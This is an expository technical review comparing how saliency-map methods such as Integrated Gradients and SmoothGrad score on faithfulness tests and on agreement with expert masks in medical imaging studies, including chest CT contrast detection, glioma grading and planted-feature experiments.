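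Before the researchers applied Otsu's cut-off, the networks ranked in the same order for every annotator. Afterwards, AlexNet ranked above Inception-ResNet-V2 for three of the annotators and below it for the fourth (0.18 against 0.20). That difference is too small to mean much, which is a good reason not to rank networks or saliency methods on such small differences using a single annotator's masks.

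Radiologists also disagreed considerably on the CheXpert images. Even for an enlarged heart, where they agreed most, the human benchmark had an IoU of only 0.720. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists draw boundaries at their own discretion and that training differs between institutions and countries. They recommend reporting the hit rate alongside IoU, because two radiologists can identify the same finding but outline it differently. A consensus mask, like the one for the lung nodules, hides this variation without removing it.

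Annotators also have a different task from the classifier. They outline everything that belongs to the finding, while the classifier needs only enough evidence to choose a label. Wienholt and colleagues use the enlarged heart as an example. Radiologists outline the whole heart, but saliency maps typically highlight the edges that best distinguish a large heart from a normal one. Both are reasonable, yet the radiologists' hit rate was 0.972 and Grad-CAM's was 0.376. Such maps may score higher against boxes than against outlines, because a box around the heart includes a margin beyond its edges. This could be one reason for the 96% in the experiment by Chapagai and colleagues, whose training hospital supplied boxes.

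Pneumothorax is also difficult to mask because radiologists recognise it partly by the absence of normal lung markings near the chest wall, and it isn't obvious how much of the area without them a mask should include.

Suppose the classifier uses only 90 pixels along the lesion's edge in the 10,000-pixel scan, and a perfectly faithful map marks exactly those. Its relevance mass is 1 and its peak is a hit, but its ROC AUC is about 0.63, its Dice score 0.40 and its IoU 0.25, well below the scores of maps A and B. A map that filled in the whole outline would score 1 on every measure, although the classifier did not use three-quarters of the marked pixels. Relevance mass and hit rate can stay high when a map covers only part of the lesion, so they suit such a classifier better than the overlap scores do. They can still be low for a faithful map if the classifier uses evidence outside the mask,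 and high for a map that only marks where lesions usually occur.

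## A chest CT experiment scored three ways

Brocki and colleagues scored the same saliency maps with one measure of faithfulness and two measures of agreement with an expert mask. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, classifies chest CT slices by whether the patient received a contrast agent, which makes blood look brighter on the scan. It labels 99.4% of slices correctly. The researchers had expert masks for 290 slices and compared seven saliency methods with a random ranking of the pixels.

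Detecting whether a patient received a contrast agent is a good task for comparing scores, although hospitals rarely need software for it. The agent brightens parts of the body that an expert can outline, and the classifier is almost always right, so there is a fair chance it uses those parts. But if the scans with and without the agent came from different machines, for example, it could have learned to tell the machines apart instead. Faithfulness and plausibility should still agree better here than for a faint lung nodule.

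### The scores and the results

The researchers calculated fidelity and ROC AUC from each map's individual pixel scores. For the Dice score, they first used XRAI to average the pixel scores over segments of the image, then measured how much the resulting region overlapped the expert mask. XRAI was designed for black-and-white Integrated Gradients, so the Dice score evaluates XRAI in its original form only for that method.

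The researchers calculated every score for maps with signs and for maps of absolute values. With absolute values, the methods that matter most for the comparison scored as follows:

| | Fidelity | ROC AUC | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | Squared SmoothGrad, 0.62 | Squared SmoothGrad, 0.96 | Black-and-white Integrated Gradients, 0.64 |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.42, last of seven | Near the middle | 0.63, second |

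Plain Integrated Gradients ranks last on fidelity, but its Dice score is almost level with the best. Both scores are for the same maps, classifier and scans.

The Dice scores of the top two methods differ by only 0.01, so their order means little. The 0.20 gap in fidelity between squared SmoothGrad and plain Integrated Gradients is much larger and is the result that most needs explaining.

### How much the rankings differ

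A rank correlation summarizes how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ methods without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places by which method $i$ moves between the two rankings. The values below are arithmetic on the published tables, not results that Brocki and colleagues report.

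| Pair of scores | Absolute values | With signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity and ROC AUC | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Fidelity and Dice | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| ROC AUC and Dice | 0.62 | 0.39 |

With absolute values, fidelity and Dice are almost uncorrelated (0.13), mostly because of plain Integrated Gradients. It moves from seventh to second, and its squared rank difference of 25 lowers the correlation by about 0.45. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.58, and the one between fidelity and ROC AUC rises from 0.69 to about 0.94.

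These results are tentative. With seven methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the correlations for absolute scores does. The methods also aren't independent, since several are variants of Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. Removing the method whose ranks differ most, after seeing the results, will also make almost any two rankings look more alike. The calculation helps locate the disagreement, but it can't establish how strongly these scores are related in general.

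Brocki and colleagues report in their abstract a "critical discrepancy" between the score centred on the model and the two centred on human experts, but in their discussion they say that the measures "roughly agreed". The tables give some support to both descriptions. Fidelity and ROC AUC put the same method first, and their rankings are similar apart from one method. Comparing fidelity with Dice for plain Integrated Gradients shows the discrepancy clearly. A reader who sees only the abstract would probably expect a more general conflict than the tables show.

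### The effect of pooling

The abstract's division into model-centred and human-centred scores also omits a difference between the two human-centred scores. With signs, ROC AUC and Dice agree less with each other than either does with fidelity, even though both use the same expert masks. If the only conflict were between the model and the experts, these two scores should rank the methods alike.

The two measures differ because ROC AUC compares individual pixels, while the Dice score in this experiment depends on averages over segments. Suppose half the pixels inside the expert mask have a value of 0.9, the other half have a value of 0.1, and every background pixel has a value of 0.2. Half of the mask's pixels rank above every background pixel and half rank below, so the ROC AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Now suppose a segmentation algorithm divides the image along the edges of the mask,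 and each segment inside the mask contains equal numbers of both kinds of pixel. Each of these segments averages 0.5, above the background's 0.2, so with a suitable cut-off the region-growing step selects exactly the mask and the Dice score is 1.

Pooling averages away grain, so it helps a grainy map whose average is right much more than it helps a smooth one. This may be why Integrated Gradients, which produces grainy maps, does better on Dice than on ROC AUC. SmoothGrad already averages out some of its grain, so pooling has less to remove.

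The Dice score of 0.63 applies to the pooled map. If the hospital's software displays the raw pixel scores of Integrated Gradients, the doctor sees a different map from the one that earned that score. The fidelity results apply only to the raw maps, because the researchers masked pixels in the order of those maps and didn't test the regions they scored with Dice. A direct comparison between faithfulness and plausibility would mask the XRAI segments in order of importance and score those same segments against the expert mask.

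### Maps with signs

Taking absolute values changes the results considerably. When the maps keep their signs, plain Integrated Gradients is last or near last on all three measures, so it ranks second on Dice only when the signs are discarded. This is also why fidelity and Dice correlate better for signed maps (0.67) than for absolute ones (0.13). Squared SmoothGrad has no negative values, so taking absolute values doesn't affect it.

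Brocki and colleagues explain the poor signed scores by citing evidence that gradient methods often get the sign wrong in complex networks, from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). To test whether a map's values add up correctly, Ancona and colleagues set $n$ random pixels to zero and compare the change in the class score with the sum of the map's values for those pixels. They repeat this for 100 random sets per image at each $n$ and calculate the correlation between the sums and the changes. If a map gives many pixels the wrong sign, its sums should predict the changes badly.

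On handwritten digits, the correlation was close to 1 for at least some values of $n$. Ancona and colleagues concluded that an image can contain evidence against a label and that the maps can show it correctly. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, all the gradient methods predicted the sign poorly, which the researchers linked to noise in the methods' maps.

Later work by Brocki and Chung, two members of the CT team, casts doubt on this explanation. The large gain they found for signed maps after training on masked pictures of food also appeared on their other two sets of photographs. The fidelity of signed Integrated Gradients rose from 15.9 to 61.8 on ImageNet and from 14.0 to 59.6 on CIFAR-10, where the fidelity of absolute values rose only from 21.9 to 34.9. If the signs had been mostly errors, ranking pixels by signed values should not have worked so well.

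They also examined one photograph of beef tartare. The strongest positive and negative values each occupied about 2% of the pixels, and most pixels in each group lay within the dish. Masking the negative pixels first raised the class score. This suggests that the network used neighbouring pixels of the same object as evidence for and against the label. A map showing this is hard for a person to interpret but may be accurate.

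The test by Ancona and colleagues sets pixels to zero, and the network never saw such images in training, so they may have disturbed the class score enough to hide a correct sign. But Brocki and Chung changed the network as well as the test, and training on masked images could have made the network's signs easier to estimate. Their results therefore don't prove that the signs in the CT experiment were right, but they do mean that an error by the method is only one of several possible explanations.

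Another explanation is that the scores based on expert masks penalize negative values even if they are correct. An expert mask marks where the relevant evidence is, not whether each pixel raised or lowered the class score. If a quarter of the pixels in the mask have values below the entire background, the ROC AUC can't exceed 0.75. XRAI's averaging can make this worse. Take a segment of a blood vessel in which half the pixels have a value of +0.04 and half have −0.03, and a segment of lung in which every pixel has a value of +0.01:

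| Segment | Average with signs | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessel | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Lung | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The lung ranks first if the average keeps the signs, because the vessel's positive and negative values nearly cancel out. Averaging absolute values instead puts the vessel first by a wide margin. If the signs are right, both averages are correct, but only the absolute one shows where the classifier was most active.

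Absolute values are therefore better for comparing a map with an expert mask. A perturbation test can use the signs, provided that masking a pixel removes its evidence without otherwise disturbing the classifier.

### What the masking did to the classifier

Masking in the CT experiment probably added evidence for the wrong label as well as removing evidence for the correct one. The researchers used black masks on contrast scans and white masks on the others, so the replacement value depended on the correct label. A black patch in a contrast scan erases bright blood, but it also makes the image look more like a scan without contrast. Similarly, a white patch makes a scan without contrast look more like a contrast scan.

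The fidelity scores show that something like this happened. Fidelity is the difference between two areas, neither of which can exceed 1, so a fidelity of 0.62 means that the smaller area was at most 0.38. The classifier's accuracy therefore averaged at most 38% over the whole masking run when the most important pixels were masked first. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier with no evidence left should be right about half the time. This one did worse, so the masked images must have led it towards the wrong label.

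A simple example shows how much the replacement value matters. Suppose a classifier uses only the average brightness of a group of pixels and reports a contrast agent if the average is above 0.5. Every pixel in the group has a brightness of 0.8 in a contrast scan and 0.3 in a scan without contrast. The table shows what happens when a test masks 40% of the group.

| Replacement value | Average with contrast | Average without contrast | Accuracy |
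|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white, depending on the label | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0% |
| Black for both | 0.48 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Mid-grey (0.5) for both | 0.68 | 0.38 | 100% |

The classifier relies on the same pixels in each row, yet its accuracy is 0%, 50% or 100%. Masking that depends on the label flips both diagnoses. When the masked pixels are mid-grey, the remaining pixels are enough to keep both diagnoses correct.

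Label-dependent masking also raises the highest possible fidelity score. If masking only removed evidence, accuracy in a balanced task would stay at or above about 0.5, so fidelity could not exceed about 0.5. The maximum approaches 1 if masking can reverse every diagnosis. A fidelity of 0.62 from this experiment is therefore not comparable with a score from an experiment that writes the same neutral value into every scan.

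The choice is still defensible, because blackening bright blood crudely simulates a scan without the contrast agent, which is a sensible way to test a contrast detector. The fidelity score then measures how well a map identifies the pixels that can reverse the diagnosis, which may differ from the pixels that supported it. For example, adding a white patch to the lung might make the classifier detect contrast agent, even if the original lung played no part in its decision.

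Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a loss in accuracy comes from such side effects. Let $L_{\text{most}}$ be the area above the accuracy curve when the most important pixels are masked first, and $L_{\text{least}}$ the area when the least important are masked first. Part of $L_{\text{most}}$ comes from lost information and part from artefacts, which are disturbances caused by the masking itself. To separate the two, they masked each image a second time in the order given by another image's map, which gives the areas $L'_{\text{most}}$ and $L'_{\text{least}}$.

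The borrowed map knows nothing about the image, so masking from either end of its ranking should remove about the same amount of information. Any difference between $L'_{\text{most}}$ and $L'_{\text{least}}$ must then come from artefacts. The artefacts in the original least-important-first run also can't exceed that run's total loss. Together, these give an upper limit for the artefacts in $L_{\text{most}}$:

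$$\delta = L_{\text{least}} + L'_{\text{most}} - L'_{\text{least}}$$

If the areas were, to use invented numbers, 0.12 for $L_{\text{most}}$, 0.03 for $L_{\text{least}}$, 0.07 for $L'_{\text{most}}$ and 0.05 for $L'_{\text{least}}$, the limit would be 0.05. Lost information would then account for between 0.07 and 0.12 of the original loss of 0.12.

Brocki and Chung applied this to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, blurring up to 20% of the pixels. After they accounted for artefacts, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad all still beat a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did best. They stopped at 20% for their main result because the model had lost most of its accuracy by 40%. The CT fidelity score covers the entire masking run, so it includes images that retain little of the original scan.

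The correction would be difficult to use on the CT experiment. Objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, so Brocki and Chung had to shift the borrowed maps by 10 to 100 pixels to make them uninformative. Chest scans are much more alike, with the heart in about the same place in most patients, so another patient's map might mark it quite well even after a small shift.

The method also assumes that a mask from another image's map causes artefacts about as strong, on average, as a mask from the image's own map. This assumption is reasonable for blurring photographs, but less so for black masks on contrast scans. A black patch over a bright vessel creates evidence for the wrong label, while one over air, which is already almost black, changes little. The artefact is strongest where the evidence is, so maps from other images would underestimate it.

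### Whether a black reference put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage

Plain Integrated Gradients measures contributions relative to a black reference image, but this experiment used white masks for half of the labels. The mismatch could explain why the method ranked last on fidelity, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

On contrast scans, the map and the test ask similar questions, since both compare the scan with black. On scans without contrast, the test asks what happens when a pixel turns white, while the map still describes the path from black. Suppose the classifier responds equally to the brightness of a lung pixel at 0.05 and a muscle pixel at 0.4:

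| | Lung pixel | Muscle pixel | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a black reference | 0.05 | 0.40 | Muscle |
| Change when a white mask replaces it | 0.95 | 0.60 | Lung |

The table gives sizes without signs and assumes a gradient of 1. The map ranks the lung pixel low, so the test masks it early in the run that starts with the least important pixels. But whitening the lung pixel changes the image more than whitening the muscle would. Accuracy therefore falls quickly in a run where it should hold steady, and the map's fidelity drops.

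The same blind spot might barely lower the map's Dice score. If the expert mask outlines blood and the lungs around it are dark, a map that gives air a low score will do well on Dice whether or not the classifier used the air. The blind spot could then lower the method's fidelity score and raise its plausibility score.

Other work makes the mechanism plausible. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the reference image as a setting that builds assumptions into the map. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* reports that even seemingly neutral replacement images affect both the maps and the pixel-masking tests used to evaluate them. Neither finding is specific to CT scans.

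The ranking fits the hypothesis only loosely. Plain Integrated Gradients has the lowest fidelity of any method in the experiment. The black-and-white version, which adds a white reference, has higher fidelity, as expected, but so do methods that use no reference, so the white reference may not be the reason.

There is somewhat better evidence that Integrated Gradients doesn't always do badly on fidelity. With ordinary training and absolute values, Brocki and Chung found that it beat the plain gradient by 22.6 to 15.5 on Food 101 and by 21.9 to 5.6 on CIFAR-10. They also used a black reference, but the replacement value didn't depend on the label. They took 200 steps between the reference and the image, compared with 25 in the CT experiment, and measured the change in the class score rather than accuracy. Any of these differences, or the switch from scans to photographs, could have helped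 Integrated Gradients.

Researchers could test the hypothesis without training another classifier. They would calculate fidelity separately for scans with and without contrast, then repeat the calculation for the scans without contrast, using Integrated Gradients with a white reference. If the mismatch is the cause, the black-reference map should do badly mainly on the scans without contrast, and the white reference should remove most of the deficit. If the black-reference map does equally badly on both kinds of scan, something else must be the cause, perhaps the small number of steps or the grain of the map.

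## A brain tumour MRI experiment with planted evidence and physicians' ratings

Jin and colleagues also scored SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on both masking and agreement with expert masks, as part of a comparison of 16 saliency methods on brain MRI. They added ratings from neurosurgeons and a test on synthetic scans in which they had chosen the feature that decides the label, neither of which the chest CT experiment had. Of the 102 papers they reviewed on explaining medical image classifiers, only 5% evaluated the explanations with both calculated scores and physicians' assessments.

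Their classifier sorts gliomas, a type of brain tumour, into lower-grade and high-grade, which helps doctors plan treatment. The scans come from BraTS 2020, a public collection with tumour outlines. Each patient has four MRI sequences, images of the same brain taken with different scanner settings: T1, T1C (T1 after an injection of contrast agent), T2, and FLAIR (similar to T2, but with fluid darkened). A three-dimensional convolutional network combines all four in its first layer. The researchers trained it five times on different splits of the data, and on average it graded 87.8% of the test scans correctly.

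Ten of the 16 methods use gradients. The other six, such as Feature Ablation and LIME, alter parts of the scan and record how the output changes. Before scoring the maps, Jin and colleagues set all negative values to zero and smoothed the result. A pixel with a strongly negative gradient therefore counts as unimportant, and the scores don't apply to signed maps or maps of absolute values.

### A score weighted by MRI sequence

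The neurosurgeons explained that they don't treat the four sequences equally. One of them spends about 90% of the reading time on T1C. Jin and colleagues therefore designed a score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), that gives some sequences more weight than others. Let $S_{m,i}$ be the map's value at pixel $i$ of sequence $m$, $G_m$ the tumour mask in that sequence, and $\varphi_m$ the sequence's weight:

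$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, r_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}, \qquad r_m = \frac{\sum_{i \in G_m} S_{m,i}}{\sum_i S_{m,i}}$$

Here $r_m$ is the relevance mass within one sequence, so MSFI is a weighted average of four relevance masses.

The weights come from the classifier, not from the doctors. The researchers blanked out the tumour in every possible combination of sequences and recorded the accuracy $v(c)$ when the tumour remained visible only in the set $c$. The weight of a sequence is its Shapley value, the average gain in accuracy from making the tumour visible in that sequence too:

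$$\varphi_m = \sum_{c \,\not\ni\, m} \frac{|c|!\,(3-|c|)!}{4!}\,\bigl[v(c \cup \{m\}) - v(c)\bigr]$$

They then rescaled the weights to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose T1C has a weight of 1, FLAIR 0.5 and the others 0. A map with 60% of its T1C values and 20% of its FLAIR values inside the tumour scores (0.6 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.47. Swapping the two percentages lowers the score to 0.33.

MSFI mixes faithfulness and plausibility, because its weights depend on the classifier and its masks on experts. The weights made little difference on the real scans, where MSFI had a correlation of 0.96 with ordinary relevance mass. MSFI also ignores how a map distributes importance between sequences, because it divides by each sequence's own total. If the classifier used only T1C, a map could put 99% of its value on FLAIR and still score 1, as long as the remainder on T1C lay inside the tumour.

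The researchers also ranked the MRI sequences by how much the classifier's accuracy depended on each, and again by the saliency map's total value in each. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.73 and SmoothGrad 0.67. With four sequences, a tau of 0.67 means that five of the six pairs are in the right order, so both methods did fairly well at this coarse level.

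### Masking against mask agreement

For the masking test, Jin and colleagues removed parts of the scan in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plotted the classifier's accuracy. The score is the difference in area between this curve and the curve for a random order, so 0 means no better than random. The table gives the averages for eight of the methods. The planted-evidence column comes from the synthetic scans, and the other columns come from real scans.

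| Method | Masking | Relevance mass | IoU | Planted evidence | Neurosurgeons' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
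| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.6 |

SmoothGrad scores better than Integrated Gradients on masking (0.29 against 0.17), but its relevance mass is less than half as large (0.16 against 0.36) and its IoU is lower (0.02 against 0.08). The scores vary widely. The standard deviations for masking are 0.25 for SmoothGrad and 0.12 for Integrated Gradients, so the order of the averages may not hold for a new classifier or a single patient.

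Across all 16 methods, the rank correlation between masking and relevance mass is about 0.16, below the roughly 0.50 needed for significance at the 5% level. Without LIME and SmoothGrad, it would be about 0.47. All rank correlations in this section are calculated from the published table.

The masking test may favour methods that resemble it. LIME, Shapley Value Sampling and Feature Ablation scored highest, and all three estimate importance by removing parts of the scan. Feature Ablation replaces the removed parts with zeros. Occlusion, which replaces them with random noise, scored only 0.13, and Feature Permutation, which replaces them with values from other scans, scored 0.05. These methods also differ in other ways, such as the shape of the regions they alter, so the pattern is only suggestive.

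### Tumours with a known deciding feature

Jin and colleagues generated synthetic tumours, round ones for lower-grade and irregular ones for high-grade, to get scans with a known deciding feature. On T1C the tumour's shape always matched the label. On FLAIR it matched in 70% of cases, and T1 and T2 contained no information about the grade. A network trained on these scans could in principle use T1C, FLAIR or both.

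To check which sequences the network relied on, the researchers made test images that showed only the tumours. When the T1C shape was right and the FLAIR shape was always wrong, the network classified 99% of the images correctly. When they reversed this, it got every image wrong. This showed that the network relied on T1C, so they gave T1C a weight of 1 and the other sequences 0. With these weights, MSFI measures what share of the map's T1C values lies inside the tumour. It tests faithfulness because the network is known to use the tumour in T1C.

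On the planted evidence, Integrated Gradients scored 0.22 and SmoothGrad 0.03, the opposite of their order on masking. If the tumour covers about 3% of the slice, a uniform map would also score 0.03. SmoothGrad only averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the scan, yet this averaging raised the plain gradient's masking score from 0.05 to 0.29 and cut its planted-evidence score from 0.19 to 0.03.

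The two tests used different networks, so this doesn't prove that the masking test was wrong. The masking test used a small three-dimensional network trained on scans of real patients, while the planted-evidence test used DenseNet121, a much deeper network, trained on synthetic slices. SmoothGrad could be reasonably faithful to one and not to the other. Running the masking test on the synthetic scans would show whether the test was wrong or SmoothGrad's faithfulness differs between the networks.

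However, a single set of networks provides some evidence that two tests of faithfulness can disagree. Jin and colleagues calculated both the masking scores and the rankings of the four sequences on the real scans, and both are supposed to measure faithfulness. For the 13 methods that have both, the rank correlation is about −0.22. Feature Ablation came third of the 16 on masking but was the worst of the 13 at ranking the sequences, with a tau of 0.27. This can happen because a method can find pixels that matter and still assign the most importance to the wrong sequence. A claim that a method is "the most faithful" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

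The planted-evidence scores correlate at 0.82 with relevance mass on real scans and at −0.01 with masking. I think this is only weak evidence that expert masks are a better guide to faithfulness than masking is. The planted-evidence score and relevance mass both measure how much of a map falls inside a tumour outline, so a method that tends to produce compact spots on tumours would do well on both.

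Jin and colleagues conclude that the methods have low faithfulness because their planted-evidence scores are all below 0.5. This may be somewhat harsh. The label depends on whether the tumour is round or irregular, so the evidence lies along its border. A network can detect a border only by comparing the pixels on either side, so a faithful map might mark a thin band centred on the border. About half of that map's value would fall outside the mask, giving it a score of about 0.5. This could explain Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.49, but not SmoothGrad's score.

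### What the neurosurgeons thought

Five neurosurgical residents and one fellow gave ratings from 0 to 10. They saw the classifier's prediction with the maps, apparently for one correctly and one incorrectly graded scan. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

They disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

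$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

One measure of the neurosurgeons' agreement was 0.16, meaning they disagreed 84% as much as people rating at random would. Another measure, Fleiss' kappa, was slightly below zero.

The average ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with relevance mass and 0.26 with IoU. SmoothGrad received the highest rating of the 16 methods, although only 16% of its values lay inside the tumour. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients have nearly identical calculated scores, but the neurosurgeons rated them 0.1 and 0.5. With so few scans and raters, some of these mismatches must be due to chance. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a larger panel, in which 14 clinicians rated maps of retinal images. A larger panel would give steadier averages but wouldn't reduce disagreement between individual doctors.

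Physicians' ratings measure plausibility more directly than masks do, but the ratings in this experiment were too inconsistent to rank methods reliably. They also did not indicate faithfulness, because their rank correlation with the masking scores was −0.08.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a doctor could use a poor map to spot a wrong prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, MSFI on the real scans differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, but the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly have told from one map whether the prediction was correct. This negative result is useful but not surprising for this task, because a classifier can base its prediction on the right tumour and still get the grade wrong.

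### Enlarged ventricles and green rectangles

Other researchers have planted evidence in real images. In *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate a person's age from a brain MRI, one on 3,027 ordinary scans and another on the same scans with artificially enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. They enlarged the ventricles by overwriting adjacent white matter with the brightness of fluid. The enlargement increased with age, from none in the youngest 5% of people to the maximum in the oldest 5%.

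Integrated Gradients located the enlargement best of the seven methods that Guo and colleagues tested, which didn't include SmoothGrad. On three measures of similarity, it scored 78% to 88% higher than the masked gradient, a plain gradient map with everything outside the brain deleted. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM typically scored more than 75% below the masked gradient because they mostly highlighted the area outside the brain. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had been the two best methods on the synthetic tumours, so even tests with planted evidence can rank the same methods differently.

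The masked gradient was the plain gradient with the background deleted. Integrated Gradients gets the same benefit automatically, because it always gives the black background a score of zero. Part of its lead over the plain gradient therefore comes from the image having a black background.

In *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* (Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues, 2023), the planted feature was a green rectangle in the corner of photographs of traffic signs. Networks learned to detect the rectangle, with the signs serving as random backgrounds. If the rectangle's mask contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. With a ResNet-50 network, SmoothGrad scored 0.86 and Grad-CAM 0.84. These figures need caution because the results for four of the 13 methods match those of other methods to the last digit, and SmoothGrad's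 are identical to Eigen-CAM's.

Szczepankiewicz and colleagues' other datasets don't have this problem. With a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, SmoothGrad scored 0.50 and Grad-CAM 0.30. On 50 categories of everyday photographs, with masks around whole objects, Grad-CAM scored 0.65 and SmoothGrad 0.48. The researchers trust the photographs less, since a classifier might recognise a frog by its legs or its surroundings. The ranking reversed when they compared the maps with an outline of everything a person would call the object, instead of a feature that almost certainly decides the label.

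### Checking that the network uses the planted feature

A network may ignore the planted feature, and high accuracy rules this out only if nothing else in the image could reveal the label. The rectangle nearly meets this condition, but the ventricles don't, because the rest of the brain also changes with age. The network trained on enlarged ventricles had a smaller average error (4.33 years against 4.87), which suggests that the enlargement helped. A more direct check would be to enlarge the ventricles in a young person's scan and see whether the estimated age rises.

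Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* why researchers also need a network that never learned the planted feature. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. When they tested the first set of networks on images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so those networks had relied on the watermark.

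All five saliency methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the watermark in these networks, but also in the networks for which it carried no information and in those trained on images without it. A researcher who had tested only the first set of networks would have given every method an excellent score. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been informative in training.

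The comparison is somewhat weaker evidence against the saliency maps than it appears, because a watermark can influence a network that has learned nothing useful from it. Networks trained without watermarks performed worse on watermarked images, with the area under the curve falling from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87, so a map that highlights the watermark for such a network may be partly right. Still, the maps for networks that relied on the watermark should have differed clearly from the maps for those that didn't, but the differences were very small.

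### Suppressor variables

A network can also have good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. The simplest example, from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has a signal $s$, a disturbance $d$ and two inputs:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The input $x_2$ contains no information about the signal, but the model needs it to remove the disturbance from $x_1$. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker for a disease differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex will diagnose the disease more accurately. A doctor who sees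 that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

If $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 6 and 5, and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives $x_1$ a value of 6 and $x_2$ a value of −5. Replacing $x_2$ with zero changes the output from 1 to 6, so $x_2$ would count as important in a masking test. In a planted-evidence test, the −5 would count as an error because $x_2$ isn't part of the signal.

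Wilming and colleagues, from Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin, distinguish between features that influence the model and features that are statistically related to the label, and argue that only the latter should count as important. This requirement is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the disease, but it is wrong for faithfulness, because a map that left out $x_2$ would misdescribe the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) raises a problem that applies on either view. If a method marks suppressors as well as related features, a developer can't tell from its map whether the model relies on a confounding feature or merely corrects for it.

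The problem also arises in images. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and compared 16 saliency methods. They smoothed the noise in some of the images, so that pixels near a shape had much the same noise as pixels inside it. A network can use these nearby pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it. They report that popular methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors. On the smoothed backgrounds, however, the network may have used some of the pixels that the methods marked outside the shapes.

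They also point out that a network may need only some of the planted pixels, so they use relevance mass as one of their scores. This score still penalises a map for any relevance it places outside the shape, including on suppressors.

Many features of medical scans could act as suppressors. For example, the overall brightness of an MRI varies between scanners, so a classifier could use healthy tissue to judge how bright a tumour really is. The network in the synthetic tumour experiment didn't need this correction, since it still classified 99% of the T1C test images correctly with the surrounding brain removed. It might need the correction on real scans, and a faithful map would then highlight healthy tissue that no radiologist would outline.

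## When the model uses evidence outside the mask

If a classifier doesn't use what a radiologist would outline, a faithful map of that classifier has to disagree with the expert mask. This can happen in three ways:

- The classifier uses a shortcut outside the lesion, such as a printed marker.
- It uses medically valid evidence outside the outline. For example, a brain tumour can make the surrounding tissue swell, and air around a lung can push the windpipe to one side.
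- It uses only a small part of the lesion, such as a stretch of its edge.

Suppose a scan consists of 100 equal patches, and the lesion covers 10 of them. The classifier's confidence in its diagnosis is 0.9. It relies on four patches that contribute 0.2 each, so masking all four lowers its confidence to 0.1. A perfectly faithful map gives these four patches equal values and the rest zero. The table shows how this map scores for different locations of the four patches, and includes a classifier that uses the whole lesion for comparison.

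| What the classifier uses | Relevance mass | IoU | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 lesion patches, contributing 0.08 each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Four patches of a printed marker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| One lesion patch and three patches of nearby swelling | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Four of the lesion patches | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Lower deletion scores are better, and a random ranking would score about 0.50, so every map in the table does very well on this test. The classifiers that use four patches score slightly better than the one that uses the whole lesion, because their confidence drops sooner. The scores against the mask range from zero to perfect.

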